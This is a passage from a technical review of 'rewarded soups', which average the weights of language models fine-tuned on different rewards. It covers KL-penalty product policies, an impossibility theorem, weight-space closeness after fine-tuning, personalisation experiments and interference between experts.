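| Second expert | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Half-half soup | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best soup, $\lambda=5/7$ | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.857 |
| Best model | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |

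The half-half soup falls 0.9 short of the best model. A better choice of $\lambda$ would recover 0.643 of this without any training. The remaining 0.257 is lost because the soup must lie on the line between the experts' weights.

The confinement hurts because the two weights need different coefficients. Both rewards have the same curvature in $x$, so the ideal coefficient there is 0.5. In $y$ the second reward curves four times as strongly, and the ideal is 0.8. The best soup compromises at about 0.71, and the formula for the shortfall gives

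$$4\,(0.714-0.5)^2 + 10\,(0.8-0.714)^2 \approx 0.184+0.073 = 0.257 .$$

For Lemma 3, $M=4$, $\Delta_1=8$ and $\Delta_2=20$, so the bound allows a gap of about 0.617, more than twice the real one.

Xie and colleagues compare only the half-half soup with the best model. They argue from the difference that developers should train each expert on a mixture of rewards rather than a single reward. The example is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because over 70% of the difference would disappear if the developer searched for the coefficient on validation data, as the original recipe recommends. It is still a fair criticism of setting $\lambda_i=\mu_i$ without checking.

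The example also shows that Hypothesis 1 can hold when Hypothesis 2 fails. Hypothesis 1 holds comfortably because the half-half soup scores −2 and −5, while interpolating the experts' scores would give −4 and −10. Hypothesis 2 fails because, for every soup strictly between the experts, some model off the line connecting them scores higher on both rewards.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Quadratic hills could describe any kind of model. For language models trained with a KL penalty there is also an exact result, which concerns the policy's probabilities instead of its weights. It starts from the formula behind DPO, by which the best policy for reward $R_i$ is $\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R_i/\beta}$, where $\propto$ means "equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". The same formula holds for a user's mixed reward $\sum_i\mu_iR_i$. Since the preference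 weights sum to one, we can split $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into the factors $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\mu_i}$ and group the terms by expert:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\sum_i\mu_iR_i(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) \;=\; \prod_i \Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R_i(x,y)/\beta}\Big)^{\mu_i} \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{\mu_i}.$$

The best policy for the mix is the normalised product of the experts' probabilities, each raised to that expert's preference weight. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive this as one case of a formula that covers a family of penalties. The result assumes that every expert has the same $\beta$ and has reached the optimum for its reward.

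A product treats compromises very differently from a coin flip between the experts. Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, and that the user weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally (the probabilities are invented):

| Response | Helpfulness expert | Harmlessness expert | Coin flip | Normalised product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
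| Full answer without them | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Refusal | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The safe full answer is neither expert's most likely response, but it is the most likely under the product because both experts give it a reasonable probability. If either expert gives a response a probability near zero, that response stays unlikely under the product.

This only works because the KL penalty stops each expert from putting all its probability on the response that scores highest on its reward. Shi and colleagues show why with an example of four responses. The first scores 1 on reward one and −1 on reward two, and the second has these scores reversed. One of the other two scores 0.5 on both rewards, which makes it the best compromise, and the other scores 0 on both. Without a penalty, one expert always gives the first response and the other always gives the second, regardless of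 which remaining response is the good one. No method that uses only the experts and the reference policy can therefore identify the better one. With a KL penalty, each expert keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy might give, and those probabilities reflect how good the response is.

Real experts are never perfectly optimal, and Shi and colleagues prove a limit on how much the product policy can lose as a result. If each expert's log-probability for every response is within $L$ of the ideal, and the KL divergence between the reference policy and each expert, real or ideal, is at most $C$, then the product policy loses at most $2e^{C}L$, measured in reward divided by $\beta$. The guarantee weakens as responses get longer, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and small errors on each can add up to a large $L$.

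### From averaging outputs to averaging weights

In logarithms, the product becomes a weighted average:

$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x) = \sum_i\mu_i\log\pi_i(y\mid x) + \text{constant}.$$

A developer can aim for this directly by running all the experts together and mixing their outputs, as in Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding method. A soup requires running only one network, but it can still come close, for the reason given in Lemma 4.

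Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the network's output for prompt $x$, and let $\theta_\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$ be the soup. If expert $i$ is near the soup, a first-order expansion approximates its output:

$$f(x,\theta_i) \approx f(x,\theta_\lambda) + \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_\lambda)^{\top}(\theta_i-\theta_\lambda).$$

Multiply by $\lambda_i$ and add up the experts. The soup is their weighted average, so $\sum_i\lambda_i(\theta_i-\theta_\lambda)=0$ and the gradient term vanishes. This leaves

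$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,f(x,\theta_i) \approx f(x,\theta_\lambda),$$

with an error that shrinks with the square of the distance between the experts. Halving the distance cuts the error to about a quarter.

If $f$ stands for the log-probabilities, the two results together imply that a soup with $\lambda_i=\mu_i$ approximates the best policy for the user's mix of rewards. This involves a further approximation, because the product formula applies to whole responses, while language models produce one token at a time. Mixing probabilities token by token ignores how well the response can continue after each token.

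Lemma 2 seems to conflict with this, since it multiplies each preference weight by a curvature. The conflict disappears if we count the KL penalty as part of the objective. For any policy $\pi$, the reward $R_i$ minus its KL penalty equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)$, where $\pi_i$ is the optimal expert. Near the expert, this divergence is roughly quadratic in the model's weights, and its curvature depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to those weights, not on the reward. Experts that are close together have nearly the same sensitivity, so their curvatures almost match, $M$ is near 1, and the best coefficients are close to the preference weights.

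A KL penalty helps averaging by keeping the experts near each other and giving their objectives similar curvature. But this reasoning applies to the reward minus the penalty, while most plots of soups show the reward alone. A user who wants the highest reward, and doesn't mind how far the model has moved from the reference policy, may do better with other coefficients.

### Equivalent networks that cancel out

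The expansion fails when the experts' weights are far apart, even if the experts behave identically. For example, consider a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose output is $a\cdot b$. The weights $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ both give 4, but their average, $(0,0)$, gives 0.

If two versions of this network differ by $d_a$ in the first weight and $d_b$ in the second, the output of the averaged network differs from the average of their outputs by $-d_ad_b/4$. In the example both differences are 4, so the error of −4 cancels the whole output. If the versions are instead $(2,2)$ and $(2.2,1.8)$, the error is only 0.01. Averaging two versions that behave alike therefore works well only if their weights produce that behaviour in a similar way.

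Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain products of this kind. Their attention layers multiply a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix, so reversing the sign of both leaves the output unchanged. Shi and colleagues tested the effect on two T5-Large models, one trained for relevance and the other for factuality. At first, averaging the weights and mixing the outputs gave similar results. The researchers then reversed the signs of the query and key matrices in the last two layers of one model. That model behaved exactly as before, but the soups became noticeably worse. The reversal was deliberate, and fine-tuning two copies of one model would be very unlikely to flip a whole matrix in only one of them.

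A related problem is that the neurons inside a layer can be in any order, so two networks trained from different random starting points may compute the same thing with their neurons arranged differently. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, shuffled the neurons in one block of a 1.5-billion-parameter model without changing what the block computed. The shuffle reduced the cosine similarity between the weights and those of the model's instruction-tuned version from about 1, which is almost perfect alignment, to 0.002.

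Li (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, learns transformations that align two independently trained models while preserving what each computes. For medium-sized language models, this almost removed the rise in loss when their weights are interpolated. The experts in a rewarded soup don't need this step because they all start with the reference policy's arrangement of neurons, and fine-tuning largely preserves it.

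### An impossibility result and its limits

Shi and colleagues prove that the best policy does not always lie among the soups. Their Theorem 2 shows that, for the KL penalty and nearly all the alternatives they consider, there is a network, a reference policy and a set of rewards such that, for some preference weights, no average of the optimal experts gives the optimal policy.

Their counterexample for the KL penalty has three responses and three rewards. Reward $i$ is 1 for response $i$ and 0 for the others, the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability, and $\beta=1$. The network has two layers, and its score for response $i$ is in effect a product $a_ib_i$. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Expert $i$ has $a_i=b_i=1$, and its other parameters are 0. Averaging the experts with coefficients $\lambda_i$ gives $a_i=b_i=\lambda_i$, so the soup's score for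 response $i$ is $\lambda_i^2$.

Now take a user with preference weights $0$, $1/3$ and $2/3$. By the product formula, the best policy has scores $t$, $t+1/3$ and $t+2/3$ for some number $t$ (adding the same amount to every score makes no difference). The soup can match them only if its coefficients are the square roots of these numbers. Those square roots add up to at least

$$\sqrt{1/3}+\sqrt{2/3}\approx 1.39,$$

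whereas the coefficients have to add up to 1. No soup gives the best policy.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is or how often it occurs. The loss is small in this counterexample. Measured by reward minus the KL penalty, the reference policy scores 0.333, the best soup 0.366 and the best policy 0.370, so the best soup achieves about 88% of the possible improvement. Setting $\lambda_i=\mu_i$ lowers the soup's score only to 0.365.

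The result also depends on which weights the experts use. The same network could produce the same three experts by keeping every $a_i$ at 1 and changing only the $b_i$. The soup's scores would then be $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3$, and setting $\lambda_i=\mu_i$ would give exactly the best policy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, if the experts differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their log-probabilities. Their theorem shows that bad sets of weights exist, but not whether training from a shared reference policy would find them.

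They also warn that even where some soup is optimal, $\lambda_i=\mu_i$ may be a poor choice, as it is in the two-weight example.

### Why fine-tuned models stay close together

All the arguments in favour of weight averaging depend on the experts' weights being close to each other. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* gives a general bound on the error from merging two models, and this bound also becomes tighter as their weights get closer.

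Measurements confirm that fine-tuning usually moves a model's weights only a short way. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that fine-tuned image models were about ten times closer to their own pre-trained model than different pre-trained models were to each other. Wang compared eight pre-trained language models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) with the instruction-tuned versions their developers released. Fine-tuning had changed almost every weight matrix, but the average size of the change was between 0.6% and 16% of the original weights.

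Wang also measured how well models predicted ordinary text along the straight line from the instruction-tuned weights to the pre-trained ones. Four models from three families showed no loss barrier. In Llama-3.2-1B, which fine-tuning had changed the most, the loss rose by about 2.7 nats, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell about fifteenfold. Most of this rise came from the last block, even though its weights still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals, so high similarity does not guarantee that the loss stays low along the line.

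Much longer training broke linear mode connectivity completely. Two Qwen2.5 models had continued pre-training on code or mathematics, and the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats along the line between each model's weights and those of their common ancestor. Ramé and colleagues were therefore too optimistic in calling a shared pre-trained starting point the only condition for connectivity. This evidence about soups is indirect, however, because each line joins a model to its ancestor rather than joining two experts trained on different rewards.

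Reinforcement learning may change a model's weights especially little. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that it changes only a small subset of the parameters, spread across nearly all the weight matrices. This appears to be mainly because the model learns from responses close to those it would already give, which require less change. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on a four-billion-parameter model's own answers to mathematics problems changed the weights about a tenth as much as imitating a teacher's answers did, though the reinforcement learning run was also shorter.

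Another possible reason is that good specialists are common near the pre-trained weights, so training doesn't have to move the weights far to reach one. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random changes to the weights of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and tested the results on tasks such as arithmetic, coding and chemistry. Random changes improved performance on a given task more often in larger models. Most of the improved models were specialists that got better at some tasks and worse at others. In models of up to eight billion parameters, picking the best 50 and combining their answers by vote mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute, although part of the gain came from better formatting. The result helps explain why specialists are nearby, but it doesn't show that averaging their weights works, because the method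 combined votes instead.

A trained model can also tolerate small changes to its weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved models in random directions and found that benchmark scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance, then collapsed. This region, which they call a basin, was wider in larger models, which suggests that soups of larger models can lie further from the experts before their scores collapse. A flat basin cannot fully explain why soups work, because a soup is useful only if behaviour changes between the experts. The flatness partly reflects the benchmarks, which count each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues measured probabilities instead, the landscape was smooth and had no flat bottom.

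Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction in which to change a model's weights and found that even a tiny step along it destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning directions were less harmful than this but more harmful than random ones. Close weights therefore make a successful average likely but don't guarantee it, because the direction in which each expert has moved also matters.

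It is less clear how closely the directions of two experts have to agree. Nikolich and colleagues trained a model twice with the same method and data but different random seeds. The two updates were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, but there was no barrier between the models. They also compared a model trained with DPO to one trained with RIFT, a method that weights examples by reward, and reported a sharp barrier between them. Those two updates were nearly perpendicular as well.

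That barrier is doubtful evidence against averaging. The test measured how likely a model was to give only the final answer right after the question, but the DPO model had learned to reason at length first. It solved 93.5% of a standard set of school mathematics problems, more than any other model, yet had the worst loss on this test. The highest loss that Nikolich and colleagues report on the line is at the DPO model itself, so the rise may largely reflect a change of style. They did not measure how many problems the averaged models solved, which would have settled the matter. Until someone does, it is safer to train all the experts in a soup with the same method.

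Averages can deteriorate even without a large barrier, as Kozodoi and colleagues found with overtrained experts. They suggest that low-rank adapters kept the experts in the same basin, and that the damage came from noise each expert picked up by overfitting. If so, a developer who checks only for a barrier can miss this damage.

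## Combinations and criteria that no model was trained on

A user's preferences can differ from the trained rewards in three ways. Suppose a developer has trained one expert for clarity and another for brevity. A user might want an unseen mix, such as 70% clarity and 30% brevity, that weights the trained rewards in a way no training run did. A user might instead want a nearby value, such as answers that a tired reader can skim. Neither reward measures this directly, but clear and brief answers are usually easy to skim. Finally, a user might want an unrelated value, such as consistency with Catholic teaching, which has almost nothing to do with clarity or brevity.

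Lemma 1 covers only unseen mixes, and only if Hypothesis 2 holds. For the other two cases, the expansion behind Lemma 4 gives a rough guide. If the experts' weights are close together and the user's reward $\hat R$ changes smoothly with the weights, then

$$\hat R\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\,\hat R(\theta_i).$$

The soup's score on any such reward, whether or not any expert was trained on it, is therefore close to the average of the experts' scores. If training for clarity raises skimmability by 0.10 and training for brevity raises it by 0.04, a soup that weights the two experts equally should gain about 0.07. If neither expert has moved towards Catholic teaching, averaging them won't help. Curvature can push the soup's score somewhat above or below the average, but it adds little of any quality that no expert has.

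### Personalized Soups

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, tested unseen mixes with three dimensions and two opposed preferences in each:

| Dimension | First preference | Opposite preference |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can easily understand the answer | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise | Includes all the background information |
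| Style | Friendly and funny | Unfriendly |

A simulated user picks one preference from each row, which gives eight combinations. The starting model was Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. A larger model, Tulu-30B, wrote pairs of responses to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4 judged which one better fitted a given preference, so the "human feedback" came from a model. Jang and colleagues trained reward models on these judgments, together with easier comparisons against neutral and bad responses, and used PPO to train six experts, one for each preference. For a user who wants expert, concise and friendly answers, they averaged the weights of the three matching experts, none of which had trained on that combination.

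The main baseline was a single prompted model trained on the same eight combinations of preferences used in the test. Each training prompt ended with the three preferences written out, and the reward was the average of the three scores.

The test used 50 open-ended prompts, from which Jang and colleagues had removed any wording that asked for a particular style. A judge compared two responses on one dimension at a time, and each response got 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A positive total over the three dimensions counted as an overall win, zero as a tie and a negative total as a loss. The win rate is the number of overall wins divided by overall wins plus overall losses, across all prompts and combinations.

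This amounts to a majority vote. If one response is more expert and more concise but the other is friendlier, the first scores $1+1-1=1$ and wins. A model could win consistently without satisfying one of the three preferences, so the win rate is a lenient measure of how well a model combines them.

GPT-4 judged 400 comparisons for each pair of methods, and 24 crowdworkers judged 240. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five:

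| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Soup of three experts | 55.23% | 55.29% |
| Prompted model, trained on all combinations | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Imitation of responses GPT-4 chose, one preference at a time | 52.99% | 52.20% |
| Tulu-7B with the preferences in the prompt | 51.68% | 44.74% |
| Tulu-7B alone | 44.04% | 42.36% |
| Ordinary RLHF on general quality | 43.57% | 46.71% |

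GPT-4 ranked the soups first, but human judges ranked the prompted model first. In direct comparisons of these two, GPT-4 preferred the soups by 174 to 154, a win rate of 53.04%. The human judges preferred the prompted model by 86 to 67, which gives the soups a win rate of 43.79%, excluding 87 ties. Neither result is decisive, because if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the human judges' about one time in seven, and at least as large as GPT-4's about three times in ten.

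The two judges also agreed more than is apparent from the totals. They picked the same winner in six of the eight combinations and disagreed only on the two that asked for expert, concise answers. Much of GPT-4's preference for soups came from the expert, concise and unfriendly combination, where the soup won 25 to 10. Without it, GPT-4's count would be 149 to 144.

The human averages need some caution because the detailed counts that Jang and colleagues published do not reproduce all of them. Those counts give averages of 57.5% for the imitation model, 57.2% for the prompted model and 54.2% for the soups. The imitation model had not trained on combinations either, so averaging weights was not the only way to handle an unseen mix, but it lost to the soups head to head, 78 to 65.

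On this evidence, soups came close to a model trained on every combination, but the experiment was too small to rank the two. The win rates are also a poor measure of the answers' absolute quality. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the soup for elementary, informative and sassy answers generated a claim that the ancient Greeks and Romans sent love messages inside bananas. The soup for elementary, informative and sarcastic answers generated two plain sentences that were neither informative nor sarcastic. Some of this is surely due to the small 2023 model rather than to averaging.

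### Adding preferences and counting the cost

Jang and colleagues next added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to 16. For the soups, they trained two new experts and kept the other six, but they retrained the prompted model on all 16 combinations. With GPT-4 as judge, the soups won 59.06% of the decided comparisons, up from 53.04%. They did no human evaluation this time, which matters because people had disagreed with GPT-4 in the first experiment. Each new style also had its own expert, so only the combinations of these styles with the other preferences were unseen.

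The main argument for soups here is that they require less training. With two opposed preferences per dimension, the number of experts grows linearly with the number of dimensions, while the number of combinations doubles with each added dimension. Three dimensions require 6 experts and give 8 combinations; ten require 20 experts and give 1,024 combinations. Jang and colleagues conclude that soups make personalisation feasible at a scale that the prompted model cannot reach.

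The advantage of soups is smaller than it looks. The prompted model is a single network, so the exponential number refers to combinations it might need to be trained on, not separate training runs. It might learn to handle all 1,024 after training on a modest sample, much as the imitation model handled combinations after training on single preferences. Jang and colleagues did not test this, which would have required withholding some combinations from the prompted model's training. The linear growth in training for soups is more certain, as is the practical benefit of adding a preference without changing the existing experts.

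Jang and colleagues also criticise the original rewarded soups experiments for mostly using reward models trained on the same data. They see those experiments as closer to ensembling, in which several imperfect measures of one quality reinforce each other, than to combining different abilities. The criticism is fair for three of the five language tasks, but less so for the summary and captioning experiments, where the rewards measured different things.

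### Preferences of different strengths

The simulated users in *Personalized Soups* wanted three things equally, whereas a real user might want a lot of one quality and a little of another. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested a range of weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a variant of DPO that trains one model for a chosen weighting of two objectives. Starting from Alpaca-7B, they trained versions with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the weight on helpfulness. They then averaged neighbouring versions to reach 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, and compared each average with a model trained directly at that weighting.

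The table shows the mean absolute difference from the directly trained model, leaving out the 50% target:

| Method | Difference in helpfulness score | Difference in harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Nearest of six trained models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three trained models | 2.01 | 2.79 |

Averaging came closest to direct training overall, but it did not reliably reproduce the same results. In five of ten comparisons, Tsoi and Dönmez found a statistically detectable difference between the average and the directly trained model, and at 90% helpfulness the gap in the helpfulness score was large. This should have been an easy test, since the neighbouring models differed by only 20 percentage points in weighting, while an ordinary soup combines two single-reward experts that differ by 100.

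These gaps don't necessarily mean that the averaged model did worse. They are absolute differences, so they are positive even when the averaged model scores better. Tsoi and Dönmez also trained each model only once, and two direct runs with different random seeds might have differed too. The experiment is better evidence that a coefficient of 0.9 may not have the same effect as a training weight of 0.9 than that soups are worse.

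Averaging did better in a comparison with many more rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained 29 experts to summarise radiology reports, each on a different measure of quality. It simulated each reader by giving a language model a description of what that reader wants, and estimated the reader's preference weights from 500 choices between pairs of summaries. For two of the readers, it used the estimated weights both as merging coefficients for a soup and as reward weights for a new mixed-reward training run.

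The retrained model won 48.8% of the decided comparisons when the simulated emergency doctor judged (95% interval 42% to 56%) and 59.1% when the ward clinician did (95% interval 36% to 77%). Retraining therefore had no clear advantage, although the second interval is too wide to rule out a large one.

Shen and colleagues also simulated five readers of short stories, defining each reader's taste as a weighted sum of criteria such as imagery, surprise and dialogue. The 16 story experts covered the same criteria, so this also tests unseen mixes. Personalised soups fitted to 500 choices won 74.7% of the decided comparisons against an equal average of all the experts. As the researchers gradually changed the taste behind the choices from literary to genre fiction, the soups became less attractive to a judge with the literary taste and generally more attractive to one with the genre taste.

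### Nearby values

Ramé and colleagues trained one captioning expert on BLEU-1 and the other on ROUGE, then scored soups of the two on similar metrics that neither had optimised. These included BLEU-2, which counts matching pairs of words as well as single words, and METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms. None of these metrics is a weighted sum of the two training rewards, so Lemma 1's guarantee does not cover them.

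As the merging coefficient moved from one expert to the other, the scores followed a curve that bulged above what interpolating between the experts' scores would predict. The best coefficient depended on which trained reward the new metric resembled. BLEU-2, for example, was highest in soups made mostly of the BLEU-1 expert. Models trained on mixtures of the two rewards produced similar curves. This suggests that the improvement comes from balancing two imperfect measures, which averaging does with less computation, and not from anything special about averaged weights.

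These metrics are very similar because they all compare a caption with the same human-written captions and differ mainly in what counts as a match. A caption that scores well on two of them is likely to score well on a third, which is not true of criteria like honesty and humour.

In a second captioning test, Ramé and colleagues started with one expert, added others one at a time until the average contained five, and scored every average on all five metrics. Each added expert widened the range of metrics on which the soup did well. The smaller soups therefore had not fully covered the rewards they left out, even though all five metrics are closely related. Of the five, only METEOR made the other scores worse when used for training.

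Training on one reward can also improve scores on another without the reverse being true. In the image experiments, training on the reward model based on photographs also raised scores on the one based on a mix of real-life and manga images, but training on the second produced a model that did poorly on the first. A developer therefore has to score an existing expert on a new value to know whether it will serve that value, even if the description of the new value is similar to that of the one the expert was trained on.

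Shen and colleagues used a human judge to test soups on preferences further from the training rewards. Most of their 21 expert captioning models had been trained on measures of agreement with reference captions or with the image. One of the researchers then chose between captions in two roles, as a photography magazine editor who likes vivid prose and as someone choosing captions for a young child's picture book. On 100 new images, the soup fitted to the magazine editor's choices beat an equal average of the experts by 84 to 7, and the picture-book soup beat it by 44 to 8, with 48 ties. In each role, the researcher also strongly preferred the soup fitted to that role over the other one.

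None of the experts was trained on vividness, but one was trained on a reading-level formula, which may have let the soups make the language simpler or more elaborate. The annotator knew the hypothesis but not which model had written which caption. The result shows that a soup can reach some values outside its set of rewards, but because one annotator played two roles, we can infer little about how often this works for other people.

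### Values that the experts do not measure

There is little evidence on unrelated values, partly because it is hard to find a value with no connection to any trained reward. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to ignore the eight combinations and pick the response that was better in general. The ordinary RLHF model, which was trained for exactly that, did best. The soups did about as well as the original Tulu-7B, which is mildly reassuring. Their experts had learned to be simple or technical, brief or thorough, friendly or rude, and there is no reason why averaging those habits should make answers more helpful overall.

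One of the simulated readers in the story experiments, "Restorative", had a moral outlook that no expert had trained on. This reader prefers stories in which a wrongdoer understands the harm and tries to repair it over equally good stories that end in punishment. The 16 story rewards measured qualities such as coherence, empathy and prose style. Even so, this reader is an imperfect test of an unrelated value, because when a story contains no wrongdoing, its instructions are to judge whether the story takes its human situation seriously. The empathy expert could help with that, so a soup could score higher with this reader without being any more likely to favor repair over punishment.

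A more informative comparison is with a model trained directly on the user's own choices, which does not depend on what the existing experts measure. Shen and colleagues gave DPO the same choices that they had used to find the soup's coefficients. The table shows how often the soup won:

| Task | Soup against DPO, 100 choices | Soup against DPO, 500 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology summaries | 37.9% | 57.6% |
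| Image captions | 7.9% | 16.0% |
| Stories | 36.1% | 49.0% |

With only 100 choices, DPO beat the soup in all three tasks. The soup did worst on captions, where most of the rewards measured agreement with reference captions, while the simulated users wanted things like vivid prose or simple words for children. This fits the idea that a soup is limited by what its experts have learned, but doesn't prove it, because the same language model supplied the training choices and judged the results, so DPO could learn that model's preferences directly. DPO also ran for the same number of steps with 100 choices as with 500, so its results at 500 may understate what it could do.

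The soups look much stronger against an equal average of all the experts, winning between 64% and 92% of decided comparisons across the three tasks with 100 choices. But the equal average is sometimes a weak baseline. In radiology, the soups beat it 91.7% of the time but beat the original model, which had no expert training, only 76.8% of the time. The soups' advantage over DPO is that they can serve a new user with new coefficients, without another training run.

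Another way to narrow the gap is to choose better rewards. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learns a set of base rewards from the choices of many users and describes each new user by coefficients on those rewards. The method uses the coefficients to steer a model's outputs, not to merge weights, but a developer could in principle train one expert for each base reward. Preferences unrelated to any hand-picked reward might then be represented as mixes of the learned rewards, even if no model was trained on those mixes. The evidence is partly simulated, because real users in the dataset had rarely judged the same responses and the researchers filled in missing judgments with synthetic ones.

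### Real users, cultures and demographic groups

Most of these experiments used language models in place of users, and *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence about how far such substitutes can be trusted. The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One had been fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings pooled, and another on the same ratings with a learned representation of each individual. The third was a generic model, and the fourth received a description of the user in its prompt. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant.

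The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as real users did. But on individual judgments, they matched people far less well than people matched themselves when asked again. They also talked about different topics and were more influenced by a response's position. The averages in *Personalized Soups* and *The Missing Coefficients* may therefore be a fair guide to which method works better overall, but not to whether a soup would suit a particular person.

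In the human results, both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic and prompted ones, but adapting to each individual added only a little to training on the pooled ratings. Kirk and colleagues did not test soups, nor did they test any of the three kinds of generalisation, since the personalised model had trained on each participant's own earlier ratings. Still, the results suggest that a personalised soup should have to beat a single model trained on everyone's preferences, which is a stronger baseline than an equal average of narrow experts. Participants' tastes could also have changed over the two years, so fresher ratings might have favoured the individual model more.

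Differences between groups may matter more than differences between individuals, at least on moral and political questions. *CuMA* (2026) argues that people in different cultures can hold conflicting but valid values, and that one ordinary network trained on all these values tends towards an average that suits nobody. It therefore routes each request through a mixture of adapters according to the user's demographic profile. The argument counts against giving everyone the same equally weighted soup, but less against choosing the coefficients separately for each group.

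*APPA* (2026), another alternative to soups, tests alignment with different populations using two sets of survey questions, one comparing countries and the other comparing demographic groups within a country. It trains models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters with a federated form of RLHF, in which the groups' data can stay in separate places, and tests them on a held-out fifth of each dataset.

If a developer applied soups to the same problem, the kind of generalisation required would depend on the group. A country with its own expert would need no generalisation. If a country had no expert, its people's views might still be an unseen mix of the views that other experts had learned. But if its people held a view that was rare everywhere else, probably no set of non-negative coefficients would produce it, and the developer would have to train another expert. Groups missing from the training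 data are the most likely to be in this position.

Ramé and colleagues think this limit could be useful. They worry that personalised models could reinforce users' biases and polarise public debate, and suggest using carefully inspected experts to limit what users can choose. Users could then adjust the mixture freely but could not easily reach behaviour that no expert had learned, though whoever picked the experts would still decide which values were available.

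## Conflicting values and larger numbers of objectives

### Similar rewards and opposed ones

Soups do best relative to mixed-reward training when the rewards are similar. Ramé and colleagues noticed this in their captioning experiments, where they judged similarity by training on one metric and measuring the effect on the others. BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of four words, was closer to ROUGE than BLEU-1 was, and METEOR was the outlier. The soups' front was clearly above the mixed-reward front for BLEU-4 and ROUGE, and level with it for BLEU-1 and ROUGE. Mixed-reward training did better for BLEU-1 and METEOR.

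Image generation showed a similar pattern. Soups beat mixed-reward training on two measures of beauty, but lost when Ramé and colleagues added safety as a third reward. The safety reward model gave high scores to images that did not closely resemble a list of unsafe words. It flagged low-quality images less often, so making images prettier tended to lower their safety scores.

Ramé and colleagues suggest two reasons. Experts trained on opposed rewards probably end up further apart in weight space, where linear mode connectivity may fail. Opposed rewards are also likely to differ more in curvature, which loosens the guarantee in Lemma 3. Both reasons are plausible, but the first is an intuition, and a looser guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss.

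Chance variation between training runs may also affect the results. When two rewards are nearly the same, a rewarded soup is close to an ordinary model soup, so it averages away some of this variation. A mixed-reward model comes from a single run and lacks this benefit. Ramé and colleagues speculate that this explains the cases where soups outperform mixed-reward models. Averaging two mixed-reward runs with different seeds would make the comparison fairer.

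Rewarded Soups also concedes that soups will probably do worse when rewards are fully antagonistic, but this isn't true if the rewards are exact opposites. If $R_2=-R_1$, a model that gains on one reward must lose equally on the other, so every model is on the Pareto front. The scores change continuously along the line between the two experts, so if each expert is the best possible on its own reward, the soups reach every available trade-off. Soups can do worse when values conflict only in part. Some models then do fairly well on both rewards, such as an assistant that gives a full answer without the dangerous details, and averaging the experts may not produce one.

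For the three conflicting image rewards, Ramé and colleagues propose first training one model on the mixture, then using it as the starting point for the separate experts. This would take one extra training run, and they report no results for it.

### How experts interfere with each other

Interference occurs when one expert's changes to the weights counteract another's. Under the quadratic approximation of rewards, the amount of interference depends on how similar the rewards are. If all the rewards are identical, the experts make the same changes, and averaging preserves them in full. If two experts change a weight by equal amounts in opposite directions, an equal average restores its original value.

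Unrelated rewards, each of which depends on its own separate group of weights, are less obvious. An equal soup moves each group $1/N$ of the way to its expert's values, so each reward reaches

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)^2.$$

The table compares this with picking an expert at random for each prompt:

| Number of unrelated rewards | Each reward in an equal soup | Each reward with a random expert |
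|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

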